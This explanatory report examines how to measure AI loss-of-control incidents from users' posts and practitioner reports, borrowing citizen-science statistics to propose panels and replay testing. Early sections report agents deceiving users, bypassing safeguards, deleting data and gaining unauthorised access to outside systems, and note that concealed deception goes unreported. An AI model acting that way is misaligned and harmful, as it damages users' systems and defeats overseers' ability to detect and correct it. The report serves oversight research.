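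The evidence may also have become easier to share. Coding agents usually leave a written record of their actions, which a user can capture in one screenshot. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so slightly better screenshots could have raised the count substantially. Suppose another 260 posts in the first period scored 4 because the screenshot cut off the user's instruction. If half of them had shown the whole exchange, the count would have been 195 instead of 65, even though the AI systems had behaved the same way. The researchers published the distribution only for scores of 5 and above, so readers can't tell how many posts scored just below 5.

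A third possibility is that different people were posting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that X attracts technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, who are quick to try new agents and know what to look for. The agent software OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and was involved in both the most-reported incident and the highest-scoring one. The team removes usernames before anyone reads the posts, which protects the people who wrote them but makes it harder to check whether the October and March reports came from similar users.

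The models may also have become more likely to misbehave when given the same work. Developers released at least eight new models during the five months, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't reliably track such a change, but they think it can indicate whether incidents are becoming more common overall. A government preparing for emergencies needs to know whether the total is growing, even if each agent is as safe as before, while someone choosing between an old model and a new one needs the rate per task.

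### How many agents were there?

To calculate that rate, an analyst would need a denominator, such as the number of tasks people gave to agents each month. The available figures are much cruder. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were built for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

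These figures show that agents were common by the end of the observatory's first study, but not how quickly their use had grown since October. They also count tools, and one popular tool may do more work than thousands of rarely used ones. Greater use is therefore a plausible but untested explanation. Developers could test it by publishing monthly counts of agent sessions, preferably with a separate count for those in which the agent could change files or send messages.

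Comparing later months without such figures will be even harder. Meta released its agent system Muse in September 2026, and Matias and Zhang say it quickly reached more than four million users. If even a small share of them post about problems, this launch alone could make the count jump.

### The summer of 2026

The observatory's next widely reported figures seemed to show another sharp rise. It recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the observatory's August release. The News International put the comparison in its headline, *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). By 9 August the total had reached 1,664. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, but that total may include the incidents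 from late 2025.

Much of July's increase was a recovery from a low month. The daily averages make this clearer.

| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's rate was almost the same as the rate in February and March. The 30 days to 7 August set a record, but with only about 23 more incidents than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March would produce over 30 days. Chance could easily account for that difference. More people were probably using agents in July than in March, so incidents per user may have fallen. The rate also halved between March and June, which needs explaining as much as the doubling that followed.

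Publicity may have contributed to the July rise. That summer, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, covered the incident in a brief dated 3 August, along with three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to organisations' systems. Matias and Zhang write that the OpenAI incident alarmed people who work on AI policy. The number of screened posts in June and July would help show whether the news prompted more people to post, but neither Sina nor The News International reports it.

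The observatory warns that its figures depend on how widespread AI tools are and how willing users are to discuss problems in public, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). InternetUA also says that the share of cases with more serious consequences rose. More use alone would not change that share, but giving agents access to more important files and accounts could.

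Some of the coverage was less careful. The News International listed the summer's security tests alongside the observatory's cases, although those incidents came to light through developers rather than users' posts. It also described a "rogue" agent that removed another gym member from a waiting list to get its user a place in a class. Three weeks before the July figures were published, Ahmed (2026) asked in *‘Going rogue’*, a *Fortune* column, whether people should stop talking about faulty models as if they were human. That objection also applies to "scheming". Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that misunderstood instructions could explain the most harmful cases in their collection, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. The harm to users is the same either way, but a developer would fix a misunderstanding differently from a tendency to deceive.

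### What users cannot post

Users can report only the deception they discover, so the collection includes covert behavior only when the concealment failed. If models became better at hiding what they did, the count could fall while the hazard grew. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that increasingly sophisticated cases would give a warning before users stopped noticing them. That is a reason to read individual incidents closely and not rely on the monthly total.

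Users also can't report what happens inside AI companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with outside researchers to investigate tens of thousands of episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. These episodes aren't directly comparable with the observatory's incidents, and they may vary widely in seriousness. Even so, the difference in scale suggests that most of the evidence is in the companies' records. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

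### Comparison with databases built from news

The observatory's collection still has many more incidents of this kind than older databases, which rely mainly on the press. An agent that deletes a programmer's folder rarely makes the news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases.

The totals also differ. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database for May, June and July 2026, while the observatory recorded 464 incidents in June and July alone. The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of harm, including a police officer's use of a number-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Most entries in one collection would not qualify for the other, so the difference in totals does not mean that the observatory detects three times as much.

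The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists about 18,700 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles. The monitor can fail to show a change in frequency because it can group many cases into one incident. In March 2026, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) recorded the observatory's nearly 700 cases as a single incident. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) did the same with the July cases. A count of entries would include one incident each time, whether the observatory had found 158 cases or 306.

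The monitor's automatic labels add further errors. The AI-generated explanation for the July entry lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms, whereas the observatory said that most of its cases had caused no major harm. The monitor labelled most articles about the March study "incident", meaning that harm has occurred, but labelled one "hazard", meaning that harm might occur. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of this problem, in which eight language models and two expert reviewers classified reports from the AI Incident Database. The study compares automated judgements with those of experts, as the observatory's 52-post test did.

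To allow for changes in attention, the OECD's news database also shows incidents as a share of all AI news. The OECD notes that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more coverage, while the observatory's ratio of incidents to screened posts rose. Both can be true because journalists may be writing more about AI in general while users post more evidence of agents misbehaving.

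Shaffer Shane and colleagues claim that the other advantage of posts is speed. News databases can take weeks or months to add a case, while software can find a post within minutes. So far the observatory has shown mainly that it can collect posts quickly. It published its July total on 28 August, early enough for research but too late to respond to an emergency. For a faster warning, someone would have to read the most serious posts as they arrived, contact the people who wrote them and ask the developer to check its logs.

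## How citizen science makes volunteer observations usable

The Loss of Control Observatory counts agents that misbehaved, but people rarely post about agents that followed instructions. Biologists who rely on volunteers have a similar gap in their data, because a naturalist is more likely to report seeing a rare butterfly than seeing none. Scientists in biology and other fields have developed ways to work with such data through citizen science, research in which members of the public collect or classify observations. Broughton and Pocock, in *The opportunities for semistructured and effort recording*, distinguish structured surveys, in which volunteers follow a protocol at set sites, from opportunistic recording, in which people submit records when they choose. Most practitioner reports about AI are opportunistic.

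### Recording effort and absence

On a complete checklist in the bird-recording project eBird, a volunteer lists every species they detected and identified. If a species isn't on the list, an analyst knows the volunteer was looking and didn't find it. Volunteers also record when they started, how long they spent, how far they travelled and how many people were watching. *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data* (Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues, 2021) follows Kelling and colleagues (2019) in calling such data semi-structured. People still watch birds where and when they like, but they record how they did it.

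Johnston and colleagues tested how much this extra information helps by using 2018 checklists from the south-eastern United States to predict where people would encounter two species. They prepared the data in seven ways and tested the predictions against 2017 checklists and a standardised survey. For the wood thrush, predictions were much worse when the data included only sightings or only incomplete checklists. For the chuck-will's-widow, which is active at night, allowing for effort, including the time of day, improved predictions most. Thinning out records from heavily visited places made little difference.

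Posts about AI are like the sightings-only data. A complete checklist for AI use would list every task a practitioner gave the model in a session, including the failures and the dull successes, and record the model version, the harness and the number of attempts.

Suppose members of a forum report 30 successes at a difficult task in May and 100 in June. If they made 600 attempts in May and 2,000 in June, the success rate was 5% in both months, and the count more than tripled because the forum became busier. The margin of error on the difference in rates is about two percentage points, so the model may have changed slightly, but not enough to triple the success rate.

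Dividing by the number of tries works only if a try means the same thing each month. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who gives up after one prompt succeeds 5% of the time, while someone who allows up to three prompts succeeds 14% of the time. If everyone started allowing three prompts in June, the 2,000 tries would produce about 285 successes even though the model hadn't changed. Analysts therefore need to know the effort behind each try as well as the number of tries.

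A checklist also records absence only for things the observer would have recognised. An experienced birdwatcher knows the local species and would have listed a wood thrush if they had noticed one. But if a programmer has never considered whether a model flatters its users, leaving flattery out of a report is not evidence that there was none. A form can include questions about flattery and other known faults, but not about unknown ones.

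### Trends when the observers change

Isaac, van Strien and colleagues (2014), in *Statistics for citizen science*, tested which statistical methods report false trends when only the observers have changed. They simulated 1,000 sites and 26 species, with virtual observers visiting some of the sites over ten years. One species kept the same range throughout, so any trend a method found for it was false. In separate scenarios, the number of visits doubled, the mix of sites shifted, short lists of one to three species rose from 60% to 90% of visits, or the chance of spotting the stable species on a visit rose from 40% to 50%.

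*Extracting robust trends in species' distributions from unstructured opportunistic data* tested 11 methods on 1,000 simulated datasets for each scenario. At the usual significance threshold, a sound method should raise a false alarm in about 5% of datasets. The table gives results from the paper's appendix for five of the methods at a medium level of recording.

| Method | No change in observers | More visits | Different sites | Shorter lists | Easier to spot |
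|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of sites with a sighting | 3.5% | 88.9% | 36.4% | 36.7% | 10.3% |
| Share of visits with a sighting | 11.4% | 12.5% | 33.3% | 72.7% | 42.1% |
| Comparison with other species (Telfer) | 1.9% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Simple occupancy model | 5.5% | 6.6% | 42.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Full occupancy model | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 7.9% | 3.1% |

Most tallies of AI posts are raw counts, and a raw count nearly always gave a false alarm when visits doubled. The share of visits with a sighting avoided that problem, but it gave even more false alarms than the raw count when lists became shorter. It gave too many false alarms even when observers didn't change, because it treats repeat visits to one site as independent. An analyst who pools hundreds of tests from a few enthusiasts would make the same mistake.

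Telfer's method measures whether a species did better or worse than the others. It raised few false alarms but was the least able to detect real declines. It also can't detect a change that all species share, so an AI version would miss the improvement if a new model were better at everything by the same amount.

Occupancy models use repeat visits to separate whether a species is present from whether people see it. Suppose volunteers visit 100 ponds twice each spring to look for newts, and each visit to a pond with newts has a chance p of finding them. The chance of finding them on both visits is p², and the chance of finding them on exactly one is 2p(1 − p). Comparing the two kinds of pond gives:

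p = (2 × ponds with two sightings) ÷ (2 × ponds with two sightings + ponds with one)

ponds with newts = ponds with two sightings ÷ p²

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ponds with newts seen on both visits | 16 | 36 |
| Ponds with newts seen on one visit | 32 | 24 |
| Ponds with no newts seen | 52 | 40 |
| Estimated chance of seeing newts that are there | 50% | 75% |
| Estimated ponds with newts | 64 | 64 |

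The number of ponds with a sighting rises from 48 to 60 only because the volunteers have become better at finding newts. The same could happen if two people checked each of 100 kinds of spreadsheet task for an AI fault that affected 64 of them. After a news story about the fault, people might look harder and report it in 60 kinds of task instead of 48, although the number affected had not changed.

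This calculation assumes that every sighting is genuine and that nothing changes between the two visits, so both people would have to test the same version of the model. A harder problem is that a pond either has newts or doesn't, whereas a model may get the same task wrong on only a third of attempts. If an update raised that share to a half, people would encounter the fault more often, and the increase would be mistaken for better observation. An engineer would have to replay the tasks to tell whether the model or the observation had changed.

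The full occupancy model, which also allows for differences between sites and for the length of each list, was the best overall. Its weakest result came when lists became shorter, and the simple version did better in that case, so adding corrections doesn't always help. When observers were consistent, the full model detected a real 30% decline over ten years in 57% of datasets. Detection improved with more records, so ten weeks of AI reports could be as informative as ten years of wildlife records if enough people took part. Isaac and colleagues found that every method was affected by at least one kind of change, and recommend collecting a little more information from volunteers, such as when each survey started and ended.

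### Many judgements of the same thing

In Galaxy Zoo, a website where volunteers describe pictures of galaxies, many people judge the same picture. According to *Galaxy Zoo* (2011), an overview of the project, each galaxy in the first phase received an average of 38 classifications. The split between the answers indicates how certain the result is, so a galaxy that 95% of people call smooth is a clearer case than one that 55% call smooth.

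Combining several volunteers' answers can improve accuracy considerably. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala et al., 2016) describes Snapshot Serengeti, whose volunteers identify African animals in photographs. Single answers were right 88.6% of the time. The most common answer among five to 25 volunteers was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.6% for individual experts.

Several accountants could likewise judge one saved AI answer. Combining their votes would reduce errors of judgement, but not the effect of chance on the model's answer. If the model produced a good set of accounts by luck, 20 accountants might agree that it was good, but their agreement would not show whether the next attempt would be good too. Testing the model therefore requires new attempts as well as more judges.

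Some volunteers are careless, so Galaxy Zoo has often given less weight to people who rarely agree with others. Pearson, Dickinson and colleagues (2025), in *Galaxy Zoo*, give the formula:

weight = (k ÷ 0.6)^8.5, up to a maximum of 1

The formula weights each volunteer's vote according to k, their average agreement with everyone else. A volunteer with a k of 0.6 or more gets a full vote, and one with a k of 0.5 gets about a fifth of a vote. Pearson and colleagues found that the formula would have reduced the weight of only 0.8% of logged-in volunteers, so they didn't use it.

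*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) describes a few volunteers who repeatedly answered that a picture showed an artifact, not a galaxy. That answer skipped the remaining questions and brought up the next picture, so these volunteers could vote very quickly and had an outsize effect on the results. In Pearson and colleagues' version of the form, that answer led to another question, and the behaviour disappeared. An AI company could similarly ask anyone who clicks "worse than before" which task got worse.

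Agreement with the majority is also an imperfect measure of skill. The project's first paper, *Galaxy Zoo* (2008), describes what makes a "good" user as subjective. The first person to notice that a model can do something new will disagree with everyone who tried the same task last month, and a formula like Galaxy Zoo's would rate that person as less skilled for it.

### Items with known answers

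Organisers can measure volunteers' skill directly by including items whose answers they already know. *Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) describes a search for gravitational lenses, galaxies or groups of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of objects behind them. The team mixed the real pictures with simulated lenses and with pictures in which experts had found no lens. Volunteers learned at once whether they had judged these test pictures correctly, and the team used each volunteer's results to decide how much that person's later answers should change the estimated probability of a lens.

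About 37,000 volunteers narrowed some 430,000 images to 3,381 that might contain lenses. After a second round, Marshall and colleagues expected the final list to include more than 90% of the lenses, and about 30% of its candidates to be real. They based these estimates on the test pictures, which left out simulated lenses that were likely to be hard to spot. Volunteers could have missed a larger share of the real lenses that were fainter or stranger than the simulated ones.

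For AI, the most useful known-answer item may be a comparison in which nothing has changed. An organiser could give testers two sets of answers from the same model, labelled as the old and new versions. If 30% of testers report an improvement, the false-alarm rate is 30%. If 45% report one when the versions really differ, only the extra 15 percentage points are evidence of a better model. Organisers could also plant errors in a set of accounts to see which testers catch them.

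### Estimating skill without an answer key

Often nobody knows the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for this situation, with errors in patients' records as the example. An analyst can start by treating the most common answer to each question as probably right. The analyst then estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, uses those rates to recalculate which answers are probably right, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

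The method works because accurate people agree with others more often. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and two novices are each right on 60%, with independent errors. The expert agrees with each novice 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the novices agree with each other 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). An analyst who knows none of the answers can identify the expert from this pattern. However, distinguishing 58% from 52% takes roughly 1,000 questions, and few practitioners have judged that many of the same AI answers.

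Once the analyst has estimated each person's accuracy, p, the best weight for their vote on a yes-or-no question is the logarithm of their odds of being right:

weight = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

| Voters | Calculation | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person who is right 90% of the time | ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) | 2.20 |
| Five people who are each right 60% of the time | 5 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) | 2.03 |

If all five novices say that a contract clause is valid and the expert says it isn't, the expert's vote narrowly outweighs theirs. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the expert has a 54% chance of being right, and a sixth novice who agreed with the other five would reverse the result. A majority vote of the five novices alone would be right 68% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone.

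The weights are right only if people's errors are independent. If the five novices had all relied on the same mistaken post, together they should count for little more than one of them. The Dawid-Skene method could make this worse, because their frequent agreement would make them look accurate. Each person also needs a separate weight for each type of work, since a solicitor who is right about contracts 90% of the time may judge code no better than a novice.

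### Filters and expert review

Experts can't check every record, so many projects use software to choose which ones they review. In Project FeederWatch, whose volunteers count birds at garden feeders, a filter flags unlikely species and unusually large numbers. Regional experts then ask the volunteer for photographs and other details. Kosmala and colleagues report that 1.3% of observations needed this review over three years. At that rate, a system that received 10,000 practitioner reports a month would send 130 to experts.

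eBird also requires evidence for birds that volunteers report in an unexpected place or season. Johnston and colleagues point out that this process doesn't catch plausible mistakes, such as when someone confuses two common local species. Unlikely records therefore shouldn't distort eBird's maps of where a species lives, but plausible errors can distort estimates of how common it is. An AI filter would have the same weakness. It would question a report that a chatbot had opened a bank account, but pass a report of an ordinary spreadsheet error that was really the user's own.

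Filters are riskier for reports about AI because the analyst is looking for things that used to be implausible. A filter based on the worthless AI-written reports that the curl project received in early 2025 would have rejected many of the accurate ones that arrived in 2026, because they had the same rambling style, and the project would have missed the improvement.

Pearson and colleagues also used a filter that could have hidden discoveries. Their software removed a picture from the queue once it predicted with 90% confidence that fewer than a fifth of volunteers would see any features in the galaxy. It removed 78% of the second batch of pictures early, including 528 that no volunteer saw. This let volunteers concentrate on more interesting galaxies, but a plain-looking galaxy could still be a gravitational lens. The team therefore showed mobile app users 22,587 of the pictures that volunteers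 hadn't fully classified, and asked only whether each contained a lens. Volunteers could also tag anything odd in their own words throughout the project.

An organisation that collects AI reports could similarly set unlikely ones aside for a replay and recheck a random sample of those it has rejected. If ten reports in a sample of 200 turned out to be true, then about 5% of all rejected reports would be true, and the organisation would know that its filter needed changing.

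### From birds to occupational tasks

Kosmala and colleagues argue that volunteer data can be as good as professional data, although two of the four researchers also worked on the Snapshot Serengeti study, which supplies some of their best figures. Volunteers typically identify species correctly 70% to 95% of the time. In one plant study, professionals were right 88% of the time, and volunteers 82% for easy species and 65% for hard ones. Professionals make mistakes too. Single experienced observers counting moose from the air in Alaska saw only 68% of the animals known to be there.

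Many people who report on AI at work are professionals in the field they are judging, which is an advantage over most citizen science. But their reports can be harder to combine than species sightings, because many task names cover very different work. A wood thrush is the same species in every park and every year, so an analyst can combine thousands of sightings. "Prepare the accounts" can mean sorting 50 payments for a small online shop or consolidating the accounts of 12 companies in four currencies.

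People change which tasks they attempt when a model improves. For example, a new model could be ten percentage points better than the old one at both routine and hard tasks, but have a lower overall success rate because people give it more hard ones.

| | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 480 of 800 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| New model | 350 of 500 (70%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

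Isaac and colleagues' scenario with a shifting mix of sites is the closest equivalent, and even the simple occupancy model failed in it. Ecologists address this problem by comparing each site with itself over time. Mountain Watch, which records when alpine plants flower, has volunteers report from fixed plots as well as places they choose, and trained staff report from the same fixed plots. AI testers could likewise add a few shared tasks to their own, so that an analyst could tell whether a difference between reports came from a demanding tester or a change in the model.

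Experts can also usually identify a bird from a photograph. Some AI work allows an equally firm check, as when an accountant compares a closing balance with the bank's or a maintainer tests a reported vulnerability. But practitioners also judge AI by personal standards, and no expert can settle whether a memo should have been shorter. Even professionals agree less on questions that call for judgement. In a survey of city trees in Massachusetts, professionals agreed on a tree's species 98% of the time but on its condition only 89%.

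Subjective reports can still be accurate in aggregate if they respond to something instruments can measure. The US Geological Survey asks the public what they felt during earthquakes. Kosmala and colleagues note that its estimates of shaking from more than 750,000 of these reports closely match those from ground sensors. An AI analyst could similarly check whether past complaints rose when replays showed that a model had become worse at a task.

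When no instrument measures a quality, such as the tone of a letter, the analyst can publish the split in opinion, as Galaxy Zoo does with its volunteers' votes. If 60% of solicitors prefer the old model's letters and 40% prefer the new model's, reporting only that the new model is worse would be wrong for the 40%.

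## Designs for a practitioner reporting system

A 60–40 split in solicitors' reports means little unless the organiser knows who was asked and what they tried. Forum posts rarely include that information. Recruited testers can supply it, but they will miss anything the organiser didn't plan for. A good reporting system therefore needs three parts: an open channel where anyone can report a surprise, a panel of practitioners who test on a schedule, and a way to rerun reported tasks on old and new versions of the model.

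Three episodes since April 2025 show why one layer isn't enough.

| Episode | Open channel | Monthly panel | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, which lasted a few days | Users noticed within hours or days | Would probably have missed it | Could have confirmed it with the same prompts on both versions |
| Claude Code's bug in idle sessions, 15 days | Users noticed, but described it vaguely | Would have found it only if members resumed old sessions that fortnight | Could have reproduced it by pausing for more than an hour |
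| Better AI-written security reports, over several months | Maintainers noticed | Could have measured the rise | Could have shown whether models or harnesses had improved |

### An open channel for surprises

An organiser has to decide who may report. Dai and colleagues list three options: users alone, users and the people close to them, or everyone the system affects. The widest option suits practitioner reports because people who don't use a system can still judge its output. The maintainers of curl didn't run the tools that produced the flood of security reports they received, and an accountant who receives a client's AI-written books can judge them as well as the client can.

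The channel should also accept reports of both single exchanges and longer histories. Most reports concern a single exchange, but some faults build up slowly. Dai and colleagues give the example of a model that has been telling someone's partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". An engineer can easily rerun a single exchange, but a person has to read through a two-week history.

A report button inside the product lets people report while the conversation is still on their screen, but only the developer can add one. An outside organiser has to advertise, which affects who reports and when. Dai and colleagues suggest that publishing interim summaries might encourage others to contribute. Readers of the summaries would also learn what to look for, so the organiser should publish each month's summary only after closing that month's count.

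Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad reporting criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, and they recommend starting with a short list of severe events. But a short list can't include a fault nobody has thought of. To allow for such faults, the organiser can accept reports on any subject but promise a quick response only to some. A person might read every report of serious harm within a day, while software groups the rest and staff read a random sample from each group.

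### What a report should contain

The form below asks for the minimum that an engineer needs to reproduce a problem.

| Field | Example | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Full version number; 3 March, 14:10 | To match the report to a release |
| Harness | Coding tool 2.1, with access to files | To separate faults in the product from faults in the model |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, no custom instructions | To notice a changed default |
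| Task | Remove duplicate invoices from a folder | To run it again |
| Tries | Four, with one prompt each | To calculate a rate |
| Outcome | Three correct; one deleted originals, confirmed from a backup | To separate checked results from impressions |
| Transcript and files | Attached, or replaced with invented ones | To replay the task |
| Similar claims seen beforehand | Yes, on Reddit the previous day | To allow for publicity |

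Eight fields will put off many people, since lack of time is one of the main reasons doctors don't report drug reactions. Software can fill in the version, harness and settings, and attach the transcript if the user agrees, which leaves the user four short questions. The outcome field should also ask what a correct answer would have been, because an engineer reading the report may not know.

The number of tries is the least reliable entry, since people forget uneventful successes. An analyst can use it to tell one failure in two tries from one in 200, but not a 5% failure rate from a 6% one. If someone sends only a sentence, the organiser should keep it as a possible lead but leave it out of any calculated rate.

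### A panel that reports when nothing has changed

Panel members test every month whether or not they have noticed anything, so the organiser knows how many tries the successes came from. Imagine a panel of 20 bookkeepers who each try five tasks a month, which gives 100 tries. Tries by one person tend to resemble each other, because the person chooses similar tasks and writes prompts in the same way. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the formula for correlated reports gives:

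effective tries = 100 ÷ [1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1] ≈ 71

With 71 effective tries on each version, the panel has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to about 72%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting smaller changes requires more people. Giving the same people more tasks helps much less, as the table shows.

| People | Tasks each | Total tries | Effective tries | Smallest rise from 50% the panel can reliably detect |
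|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 71 | 22 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 138 | 16 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 286 | 12 points |
| 110 | 5 | 550 | 393 | 10 points |

At this correlation, 20 people can't provide more than 200 effective tries, however many tasks they do. These figures assume that different people test each version. If the same 20 people test both, lasting differences between them cancel out, and the smallest detectable rise could fall from 22 points to about 18. A panel this small can therefore detect a large gain in ability but not the modest gain that a typical new version might bring.

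The risk of false alarms grows with the number of panels. An analyst who tests 15 occupations every month at the 5% level should expect nine false alarms a year even if no model ever changes. Dividing the 5% among the 15 tests would reduce this to about one every 20 months, but each panel of 20 could then reliably detect only rises of about 29 points or more.

A sequential test, like the gambling test that Dai and colleagues used on vaccine reports, controls false alarms at a lower cost. In a version for panels, each member gives the same task to the old and new versions without knowing which is which. The analyst sets aside the tasks that both versions pass or both fail. For each occupation, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets half of the current total, before each remaining result, that the new version was the one that passed:

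- If the new version passed, the total grows by half.
- If the old version passed, the total halves.

If the analyst raises an alarm at £300, the chance of any false alarm across the 15 occupations is at most 15 in 300, or 5%. A member's habits can't cause a false alarm, because they affect both versions equally.

Now suppose the new version is better, so that it alone passes 15% of tasks and the old version alone passes 5%. The new version should then win about three-quarters of the disagreements. After 33 wins and 11 losses, the £1 has become about £316, and the alarm goes off. The versions disagree on a fifth of tasks, so reaching 44 disagreements takes about 220 tasks, or a little over two months. The panel has detected a ten-percentage-point gain that the simple monthly comparison would usually have missed.

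The 5% limit applies to one pair of versions, so every new release needs a new set of bets. To watch for declines as well, the analyst would add a second gambler for each occupation to bet on the old version, and would raise the threshold to £600.

A panel also avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, in which programmers refused to work without AI. Panel members compare two versions of AI, so nobody has to give it up. The organiser should recruit some people who rarely use AI, and include a few shared tasks and some comparisons of a version with itself. Fifteen panels of 20 people would make 1,500 tries a month. If each try takes half an hour and members earn $50 an hour, the rate METR paid, paying them would cost $37,500 a month. Paired tests would cost more, because members have to judge two answers to each task.

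### Staff surveys and task counts inside AI companies

AI companies already use their own staff as a kind of panel. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey and criticises it in detail.

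The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 49% or zero.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question again, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one unclear. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it read only summaries of the conversations. But because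 Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, its corrections could only make the model look less capable.

The survey's wording may have had the same effect. Its title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of safety precautions, and its introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out" that level. The central question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an answer option such as "<1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also wants Anthropic to say how long each respondent had used the model.

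Even with a good question, 16 people is a small sample. If those employees had been chosen at random, the five initial answers would be consistent with anything from 14% to 56% of similar staff answering that way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, also saw clear potential for groupthink and for social and professional pressure, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic released the model under the lower level, ASL-3. In a later instalment, thezvi agreed with that decision but argued that the process behind it was breaking down.

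METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests rather than the survey. It also relied on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This lack of reports is stronger evidence than it would be for a rare fault, because many researchers would notice a model that could do their jobs. But it doesn't rule out that a company or weapons programme secretly automated its research.

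OpenAI counts completed tasks instead of asking staff to forecast. It published its latest figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes summarises them in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Research tasks given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work, October 2026 | 46% |
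| Four to eight hours of human work, March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models, August to October 2026 | 25% |

These figures are more useful than an overall claim because they describe particular kinds of work over stated periods. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports one such overall claim, that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day. A panel of 20 people could have detected a rise from 23% to 46%, which takes about 63 effective tries on each side of the comparison.

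OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in capability. If agents did only the two kinds of work in the last two rows of the table, at constant success rates, increasing the share of monitoring from a fifth to a half of tasks would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 52%. OpenAI could settle the question by saving a sample of the March tasks and giving them to the October agents.

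OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The researchers didn't have to guess how long work would have taken without AI, but their answers are hypothetical because nobody had to give anything up.

### Replay on old and new versions

Replay is the only layer that can show whether the model itself has changed. It works best when the engineer varies the model and the harness separately. Suppose several bookkeepers report that a new release can finally reconcile their accounts. An engineer runs their tasks 100 times with each of the four combinations of model and harness and gets these results.

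| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% |
| New model | 25% | 60% |

The bookkeepers are right that the product has improved, from 20% to 60%. But the old model reaches 50% with the new harness, so most of the gain came from the harness. The new model adds five points in the old harness and ten in the new one, and chance could explain both differences.

The organiser has to prepare for replay before a complaint arrives, because a developer may withdraw the old version soon after releasing the new one. Developers could agree to keep each version available to investigators for six months. If they won't, the organiser can run the shared panel tasks on every version as it appears and save the answers. The saved answers would show whether the model had changed on those tasks, but investigators could not directly compare the old and new versions on other tasks that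 practitioners complain about.

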